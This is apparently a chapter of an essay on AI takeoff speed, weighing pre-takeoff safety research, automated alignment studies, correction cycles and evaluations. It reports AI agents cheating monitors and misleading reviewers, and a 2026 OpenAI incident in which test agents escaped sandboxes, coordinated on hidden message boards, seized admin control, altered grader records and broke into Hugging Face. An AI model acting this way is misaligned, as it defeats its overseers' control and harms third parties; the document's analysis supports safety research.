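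MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly want people to build and test AI tools for making decisions before the takeoff, while they have time to learn which ones to trust. They also favour early work on laws about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. AI might later write much better drafts of these laws, but people can use the drafts sooner if they already understand the questions.

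### How much of the work would happen beforehand

An invented example shows how strongly takeoff speed affects the value of research done before it. Suppose people do 1,500 researcher-years of safety work before the takeoff. During the takeoff, AI labour is worth 20,000 human researchers, and developers give 20% of it to safety. AI then does 4,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, so

earlier work's share of the total = 1,500 / (1,500 + 4,000 × length of takeoff in years)

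Safety research that people do before the takeoff makes up 27% of the total if the takeoff lasts a year and 82% if it lasts a month. After four and a half months of takeoff, AI has done as much safety research as people did beforehand.

The result depends on both the length of the takeoff and the share of AI labour that goes to safety. Each entry in the table is the percentage of all safety work that people did before the takeoff.

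| Share of AI labour given to safety | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 98% | 88% | 79% | 43% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% | 27% | 7% |
| 50% | 64% | 23% | 13% | 3% |

The top row uses the share in Cotra's pessimistic example, 100 workers out of 100,000. At that share, AI adds very little safety work even over five years, so a slow takeoff provides a lot of AI labour for safety only if companies redirect it from other work.

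With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year before the takeoff has three times as much leverage if the takeoff lasts a month as if it lasts a year, because the total amount of work is a third as large. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument for aiming research at a fast takeoff.

Preparing to use AI labour, by contrast, has more leverage in a longer takeoff. Suppose a campaign persuades companies to give 21% of their AI labour to safety instead of 20%. That adds 200 researcher-years if the takeoff lasts a year and about 17 if it lasts a month. This raises total safety work by 3.6% in the longer takeoff and 0.9% in the shorter one, so the campaign has four times as much leverage in the longer takeoff.

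AI labour would probably also grow during the takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated from early 2025 trends that it would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort. They expected the computing power available for running AI to grow about 2.5 times each year, and the work done per unit of computing power to grow about tenfold. If AI labour in the example grew at this rate, a one-year takeoff would bring about 30,000 researcher-years of safety work instead of 4,000, and the earlier work would be only 5% of the total. In a one-month takeoff, the earlier work would still be 80% of the total.

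However, half of the AI labour in that growing one-year takeoff would come in the last two and a half months, when the systems are most capable and hardest to control. People would lose half of the expected safety work if they stopped trusting the systems at that point.

The percentages also understate the value of early work that makes AI labour usable. If people can check only a quarter of what the AI produces and have to discard the rest, the 4,000 researcher-years a year shrink to 1,000. A better way of checking, developed before the takeoff, might raise the usable share from a quarter to a half. That would add 1,000 researcher-years in a one-year takeoff, two-thirds as much as all the earlier research combined, but only 83 in a one-month takeoff.

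However, the example overstates the value of AI labour where steps must happen in sequence. Cotra expects some deep theoretical problems to need three or four insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred AI systems can search for the first insight together, but they can't usefully look for the second until one of them has found the first. If each insight takes at least two weeks however many researchers there are, a one-month takeoff has time for only two. For a problem that needs four, people have to find the first two before the takeoff, even if AI labour during that month equals hundreds of researcher-years.

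### AI researchers on measurable problems

Agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, can already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), these agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Anthropic's blog calls the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title describes it better.

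For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's methods. They couldn't see the test questions or train the model on answers from a stronger model.

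The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the new method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, a model that goes from 60% to 90% on a test of honesty closes three-quarters of the gap. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method that left even one score unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

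For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. Methods selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the faults in longer simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

But the comparison with people is uneven. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal, but they couldn't revise it after seeing how well it worked. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that AI can try far more methods than people can, not as a direct contest. They put the agents' cost at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

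They also ran an early test closer to Cotra's plan, in which one generation of AI helps align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's training. This is encouraging, but the audit covered only the same ten faults, and Sonnet had been trying to raise that score.

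Two other studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme support the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at developing ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

People can specify in advance how to measure success on all of these problems, so the agents are useful against faults people already know how to test for, but not against the hidden faults that worry Wentworth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to improve. Early researchers can therefore multiply the value of later AI labour by turning a vague worry into a test, as long as a high score means the problem is solved.

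The agents could also try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on such faults will be slower than progress in making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

### AI researchers on open-ended problems

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

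For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper, and the two scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They reviewed earlier work, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They began with ideas that the original authors considered reasonable. But they rejected good ideas after small, weak tests, and when a line of work failed, they made their claims more modest instead of looking for a better approach. One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI credit unspent.

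AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the team repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools, and saw most of the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

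Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. AI that can only do the measurable part of research speeds up a project less than the AI's total output suggests. Suppose a safety project takes ten months of engineering and two months of human judgement about what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the engineering instantaneous, the project still takes two months, which is too long for a one-month takeoff.

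Cotra's period begins only once AI has automated AI research, so these weaknesses might be gone by then. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that faster AI progress may not require open-ended research. If companies can make AI much more capable just by improving measurable scores, the takeoff could start while AI is still bad at the less measurable parts of safety research. This would be one version of Cotra's fear that AI could gain abilities in an unhelpful order.

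### Whether people can check the work

An AI that wants to escape human control has a reason to do bad safety research on purpose. Wiblin suggested that alignment is therefore the worst job to give an untrusted AI. Cotra disagreed, because the danger applies to all the protective work in her plan. Such an AI would have just as much reason to sabotage biodefence if it might later want to threaten people with a pathogen, or to weaken tools that help people reason clearly if clear reasoning would expose it.

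She is nevertheless fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems by limiting what those systems can do, studying their inner workings and checking their output. The difficulty is deciding how much to check, because people become the bottleneck and lose much of the benefit of AI labour if they check everything, but may give a misaligned AI the chance to take over if they check too little.

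In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as a success. But the count excludes any cheating that the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

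In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain how safety research by AI could mislead people even if the AI has no wish to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in consistent ways. One such task is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a much more capable AI in the real world. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate of whether the next model is safe.

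A calculation with invented numbers shows how combining results can go wrong. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, so that the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is still 33%. People who mistook these results for independent ones could approve a dangerous model even if every paper were correct.

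Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI could make it worse:

- Training on human approval favours errors that people miss, as Wentworth argued about RLHF.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For instance, it might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.
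- AI can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of its arguments may be too difficult for anybody to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that people could deploy a misaligned AI before later experiments expose the error. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, but it applies to every generation of AI in Cotra's plan. If people have a 5% chance of approving a misaligned successor at each step, they have about a 60% chance of getting through ten steps without making that mistake. If the chance of a mistake at each step is 1%, they have about a 90% chance. A slow takeoff may involve as many steps as a fast one, but it gives people longer to check each of them.

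One reply is to give AI tasks that people can check. Chen and colleagues chose well-known faults partly so that they could use benchmarks, rather than human opinion, to judge whether a method worked. This avoids much of the problem of judging individual results, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide whether good scores on all of them make a model safe.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make AI better at tasks that people can't easily check. Developers could train AI on similar but easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. They could also divide a difficult judgement into smaller, easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller judgements may still be hard, and existing methods don't deal well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

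They don't conclude that people should give up on automated safety research, and they suggest experiments that researchers can do before the takeoff. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Non-experts could use AI to judge questions whose answers experts already know, to test whether it makes their judgments more accurate or only more confident. If the takeoff lasts years, people could run such experiments on each new generation of AI before relying on its research, but if it lasts a month, they would have to rely mostly on what they had learned from much weaker systems.

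## How many rounds of correction there may be

Testing a new generation of AI takes time, and so does repairing whatever the tests reveal. The number of times people can do both during a takeoff is roughly

rounds of correction = length of takeoff / length of one correction cycle

If each round of correction takes two months, a six-month takeoff leaves room for three rounds and a three-year takeoff for eighteen. If one round takes longer than the whole takeoff, people finish none and have to rely on the safeguards they had at the start.

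Only repairs that depend on earlier ones count as separate rounds. A company can fix twenty unrelated faults at once in a single round, but it needs another round if a fix fails or the next model has new faults.

It also matters how much AI improves while a round is under way:

growth during one cycle = 2^(length of cycle / doubling time)

If AI's ability on some scale doubles every four months, it increases by a factor of 1.4 during a two-month cycle, compared with a factor of four if it doubles every month.

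The fewer rounds of correction there are in a takeoff, the more ability grows in each round. If ability grows a thousandfold over the takeoff, it grows about 1.5 times per round with eighteen rounds and tenfold per round with three. A short takeoff therefore gives people fewer attempts, and they learn less from each one about the next system.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time AI takes to go once around the loop of improving AI the "generation time", and argues that researchers have neglected it. Suppose each generation is twice as able as the last. If every generation takes two months, growth is exponential. But if the first takes two months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the generations together take no more than four months, and in theory ability becomes infinite by then. A team with a one-month correction cycle would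 get four rounds, and the last would have to deal with every generation from the third onwards.

Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero, and finds it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This would happen if successive generations took two months, one month, two-thirds of a month, half a month and so on, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

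Training runs and experiments limit how short a generation can be, but that limit may not be permanent. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so AI might keep shortening them. If a generation took two weeks and a correction cycle took three months, each correction would arrive about six generations late.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

In Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, takeoff runs from AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He divides it into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first. The speed is how quickly developers increase the effective compute in their largest training runs.

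| Davidson's case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Length of takeoff | Growth during a two-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 0.5 years | 2.2 times |
| Median | about 3,000 times | about 20 times | about 3 years | 1.6 times |
| Conservative | 100 million times | about 3 times | 16 years | 1.2 times |

Effective compute had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. In the median case, Davidson expected that spending would grow more slowly during the takeoff but algorithms would improve twice as fast, partly because AI would help with the research.

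Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the distance. The distance may be short, because modest differences in brain size seem to make a large difference to intelligence, and because automating just a fifth of a job is hard in practice. It could also be long, because the economy contains a wide variety of tasks and AI seems much better suited to some than to others.

Davidson gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year and 10% to one lasting less than three months. When he instead measured takeoff from when 20% of AI research is automated to when all of it is, the chance of less than a year fell to about 10%. This takeoff starts earlier because he expected companies to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

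The period from full automation to superintelligence matters most for correcting dangerous systems, and Davidson's best guess was that it would last less than a year. All these estimates date from around 2023 and are best treated as historical rather than current forecasts. Davidson's model left out data, and it assumed that ability rises smoothly and that systems are used as soon as they are developed.

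More recent work focuses more on what could cause a fast takeoff than on how long one would last. Forethought thinks software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after AI automates AI research, even if the stock of chips stayed the same. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues urged governments to prepare for such an acceleration. The group includes AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

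Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) contains a warning that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. If three years of progress at the current pace took three months, a company that needs three months for each round of correction would have one round, instead of twelve, to deal with the same changes.

Chan and colleagues think that limited hardware, the difficulty of fully automating research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories.

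### Whether AI is already accelerating its own development

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, and fade if it is below one. If an improvement makes AI 10% better and the number is 0.9, it leads to a further 9% in the next cycle and 8% in the one after. If the number is 1.1, those gains are 11% and 12%. Early on, the two cases would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

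People could therefore pass the threshold before they see any acceleration, or see rapid progress without having passed it, for instance because companies keep buying more chips. A developer who expects three years of correction cycles might have only a few months, and couldn't tell which from the recent pace of progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate where the threshold lies. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI, and ask whether one extra point leads to enough better research to produce another point. The chain has three links:

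- A more capable AI increases the amount of effective research. Nobody has a good estimate of how much.
- More research makes algorithms more efficient. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more research eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Past models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

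Multiplying the links gives a threshold of about 15%. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, algorithms become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. AI could then keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, which means each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

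The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research. But it could be too low for the present. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain was really only twofold, the recent figure would be 9% under the same assumption. The calculation gives a reason to doubt that AI had passed the threshold, but little basis for confidence about the next year. In a note published by METR, two members of the team called their estimates a very loose first draft and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

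Most other evidence of rising feedback comes from the companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions. A 2026 model beat human researchers 64% of the time in that comparison, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Stan reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

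How much AI speeds up research by doing a share of the work depends on how long the rest takes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if the remaining work is what delays each project, or larger if AI also helps people with their share.

Agents have achieved much less on a task that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a recent record and made only small contributions. This fits the worry that AI may quickly use up the easy improvements.

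Computing power could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training. If new ideas always need experiments on that scale, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. The takeoff would then last longer, and people would have time for more rounds of correction.

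Cunningham and colleagues, like Cotra, think rapid progress is more likely to come first in tasks that are easy to check. AI might then become much better at finding weaknesses in the software that confines it, but remain bad at judging what an odd incident implies about its successor.

### How long correction took at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how long a correction cycle can take. OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and they used it to get out of the sandboxes.

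OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. On May 8, an agent needed files it couldn't reach and tried, unsuccessfully, to get onto the internet through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents were getting onto the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed around then.

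On June 26, agents in the hacking test took administrative control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff linked the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Staff then discovered how much control the agents had gained, took the service offline and blocked the weakness. The leaders handling incidents still didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

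OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, agents found another way out through a different weakness and built a new message board out of folder names. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

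The length of the correction cycle depends on which fault one has in mind.

| What OpenAI did | Starting point | End point | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the first weakness | July 5, alert about the failed service | July 6 | 1 |
| Traced the attack | July 11, attack begins | July 20 | 9 |
| Stopped training the model mainly responsible | July 11, attack begins | July 25 | 14 |
| Blocked the hacking test | About May 26, staff see forbidden internet access | July 20 | 55 |
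| Published a diagnosis and a repair plan | About May 26, staff see forbidden internet access | August 26 | 92 |

The one-day repair closed one hole, but the agents found another within a day of the tests resuming. The deeper fault was that the model had learned to look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones failed.

Training had taught the model to do this. OpenAI later found that agents sometimes earned rewards for breaking into parts of their environment to finish a task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. So the delay after May wasted time and also risked making the fault worse, because each further week of training could reinforce it.

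The test made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were from this group.

Stopping the model on July 25 contained the problem but didn't correct it. OpenAI then spent several weeks finding the cause, reviewing the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. The August report lists some changes as complete and others as in progress. According to Stan, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by September 28, which suggests it didn't consider its existing safeguards sufficient. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for one round of correcting the deeper fault, though it may be too short.

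### Rounds in six weeks, six months and three years

The table shows approximately how many rounds of correction, at these intervals, would fit into takeoffs of three different lengths. The figures in brackets show how much ability would grow during each round if it grew steadily by a factor of a thousand over the whole takeoff. We assume thousandfold growth only to make the three takeoffs comparable.

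| Length of cycle | Six-week takeoff | Six-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 (10 times) | 13 (1.7 times) | 78 (1.1 times) |
| 55 days | None | 3 (8 times) | 20 (1.4 times) |
| 92 days | None | 2 (32 times) | 12 (1.8 times) |

On a 92-day cycle, OpenAI would be less than halfway through its first correction when a six-week takeoff ended. A six-month takeoff would give it time for a second attempt, but on a system 32 times as capable as the one it first studied. Only a three-year takeoff would resemble ordinary engineering, with about a dozen attempts and moderate changes in the system between them. If going from full automation to superintelligence takes less than a year, as Davidson guesses, there would be time for fewer than four attempts.

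In the earlier example with five hidden faults, if each round has a 20% chance of removing each remaining fault, the two rounds that fit in a six-month takeoff with a 92-day cycle give a 0.6% chance of removing all five. Cutting the cycle to 14 days would allow thirteen rounds and raise the chance to 75%. Keeping the 92-day cycle and stretching the takeoff to three years would raise it slightly less, to 70%, because it would allow about twelve rounds.

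The same improvement would add only about 3 percentage points in a six-week takeoff, which would still allow just three rounds. In a three-year takeoff the gain would be limited to about 30 points, because people would probably have succeeded without it. So work that speeds up correction has the most leverage when the takeoff lasts for months. The example favors short takeoffs, because it assumes that a round is just as effective when AI has become 32 times as able as when it has barely changed. Faults that testing cannot reveal would also remain, however many rounds there were.

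A company can also gain rounds of correction by pausing. Once OpenAI stopped training the model behind the attack, the model stopped getting more capable while staff studied it. But a pause covers only the company's own systems, and competitors can keep improving theirs unless they pause too.

### Why cycles might get shorter or longer

Much of the 92 days passed because OpenAI did not act on information that somebody there already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Delays like this should be easier to remove than delays in the research itself.

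OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says its new monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That tests the monitors on a case OpenAI already knew about, but the agents' behaviour was blatant enough to make the claim plausible.

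Faster alerts would shorten only part of the cycle. If monitoring had cut the 55 days between the first sighting and the block on testing to one day, the 37 days of diagnosis and planning would have remained, for a total of 38. A six-week takeoff would then have room for one round, and a six-month takeoff for almost five.

AI could also shorten those 37 days. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested took two days to find ways to reduce a well-understood fault in a small model. If AI cut the diagnosis and repair to a week, each round would take eight days, and people could complete five in six weeks. In a thousandfold takeoff, ability would still grow almost fourfold during each round, and someone would have to decide whether to trust the AI's diagnosis.

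Other parts of the cycle are harder to shorten. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for several days, every check for it takes at least that long. If a model acquired a fault in training, people may have to repeat the training and then wait to see whether the fault returns.

Faults that are harder to diagnose could also make cycles longer. The agents behind the attack tried to deceive their test's automated graders, sometimes by erasing or altering records of their actions. But they described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. A model that hid its reasoning, or behaved well whenever it suspected a test, could take much longer to diagnose.

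Faults can also spread between systems. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrative control. The next day, staff disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 29, staff found and shut down another version of the original model. When thousands of agents share discoveries, one correction may involve cleaning up everything they have built and everything their successors have learned from it.

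Suppose the first round of correction takes three months. If each later round takes 20% longer than the one before because the faults get harder, people complete six rounds in three years, instead of the 12 they would complete at a constant pace. If each round is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month, they complete 30. In a six-month takeoff, they complete one round if the rounds get longer at that rate and two if they get shorter. People get faster at correcting AI partly by doing it, and a six-month takeoff ends before they have had much practice.

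### How far one incident can be a guide

The incident may make correction look slower than it needs to be. OpenAI was running a research model that it didn't intend to release, without the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use could reduce the tendency to attack computer systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says this was the first known case in which a group of AI agents carried out an unauthorised attack, so nobody had practised responding to one.

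In other ways, OpenAI was lucky. The agents, which were looking for answers to a test, crashed a service and left readable notes. Their victim announced the break-in, and people had time afterwards to study what had happened. An AI that wanted to keep its access would have reasons to avoid being noticed and studied. People might then start the correction cycle much later, or discover the fault only through a failure they couldn't recover from.

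Even the improved response depends on tools that OpenAI didn't have ready in July. In August, it was still developing a system to stop every test of a given kind at once, and another to shut tests down automatically if the people on call don't respond. A company could build such tools after its first serious incident and still use them for most of a three-year takeoff, but in a six-week takeoff they would help only if they were already working at the start.

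## What evaluations are worth at each speed

People can't correct a fault or switch on a safeguard in time unless they know they need to. They learn this mostly from evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. In diagnostic testing, researchers study a system to improve it. In trigger testing, a company or government decides in advance that a certain result will trigger a safeguard, such as much stronger security around a model that can break into well-defended networks.

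Diagnostic tests are worth more when people have time for several rounds of correction. Suppose researchers notice a new fault as takeoff begins, spend three months building a test for it, and need another three months for each round. A three-year takeoff gives them eleven rounds and a six-month takeoff gives them one. A six-week takeoff ends before the test is ready. Having the test beforehand would add one round to each of the longer takeoffs, which doubles the number of attempts in the six-month case but hardly matters in the three-year one. In the six-week case, they would see the fault but have no time to repair it.

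The tests also get better in a slow takeoff. Researchers can compare a model's scores with what it later does for customers, find out which tasks gave misleading results, and write better tasks for the next model.

Trigger tests depend more on preparation. Many AI companies have made "if-then commitments", which are promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model gains a given ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended these commitments even though many were vague and poorly justified. He thought mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should publish imperfect commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products.

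This is good advice for a slow takeoff, where a company can lower a threshold after discovering that it was set too high. In a fast takeoff, a company probably won't have time to revise the commitment it starts with, but a rough commitment is still better than a polished one that comes too late.

A trigger can therefore work in a fast takeoff only if the test, the threshold and the response all exist beforehand. Without an agreed threshold, people will argue about whether a score is alarming while the next model is already training. If nobody has prepared the response, even a correct alarm achieves little. Because a prepared response still takes time to carry out, the test has to detect signs that appear before the dangerous ability does.

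### How much warning a test must give

Suppose a test takes three months to build and one month to run, and the safeguard it triggers takes six months to install. If neither exists yet, somebody has to start work ten months before the danger arrives. Running the test and installing the safeguard take the last seven months, so the test has to give a warning about a model that is still seven months from being dangerous.

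How hard this is depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. That improvement follows from AI's doubling time, as does growth during a correction cycle.

| What already exists | Time needed before the danger | Growth if ability doubles every four months | Growth if ability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | 5.7 times | about 1,000 times |
| The test | 7 months | 3.4 times | 128 times |
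| The test and the safeguard | 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |

At the slower rate, the test has to provide a warning from a model about 30% as able as the dangerous one. That model may well show a weaker form of the same ability, such as breaking into badly defended networks. At the faster rate, the tested model is less than 1% as able as the dangerous one and might show no recognisable warning signs.

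Installing the safeguard beforehand makes the problem much easier, because the test then only has to catch a model half as able as the dangerous one, even at the faster rate. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore put more effort into having safeguards ready than into making tests more sensitive. In a slow takeoff, a good test can save a company from installing safeguards long before it needs them.

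The table assumes that people start a new test as soon as it could detect a warning sign. If they test only every three months, the sign could appear just after a test, so they need up to three more months of notice. Even if the safeguard is ready, the test might have to catch a model half as capable as the dangerous one at the slower rate, or one-sixteenth as capable at the faster rate.

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability show how short the time between risk levels can be. The company first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model seven months later, in September. If OpenAI had started work at the High rating on a safeguard that took six months to build, it would have finished about a month before the Critical rating. If progress had been twice as fast, the same work would have finished two and a half months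 after the Critical rating.

Evaluators can gain some time by judging models that don't exist yet. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create a danger through automated AI research or through a model copying itself out of human control. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it started from that finding and checked that the new model was such a small improvement, with no important change in its design or training incentives. But a finding like this covers a certain amount of progress, so it expires sooner when progress is faster. If it holds until ability has grown fourfold, it lasts eight months when ability doubles every four months and two months when ability doubles every month.

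### How quickly tests wear out

People learn little from a test that every model fails or every model passes. Some of the hardest tests have gone from the first case almost to the second in about a year.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, extremely hard mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games that people can solve | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |
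| CORE-Bench, reproducing the results of published research | About 20%, 2024 | Close to the maximum | 15 months |

The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). They aren't strictly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between. The ARC Prize Foundation measured the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the CORE-Bench scores.

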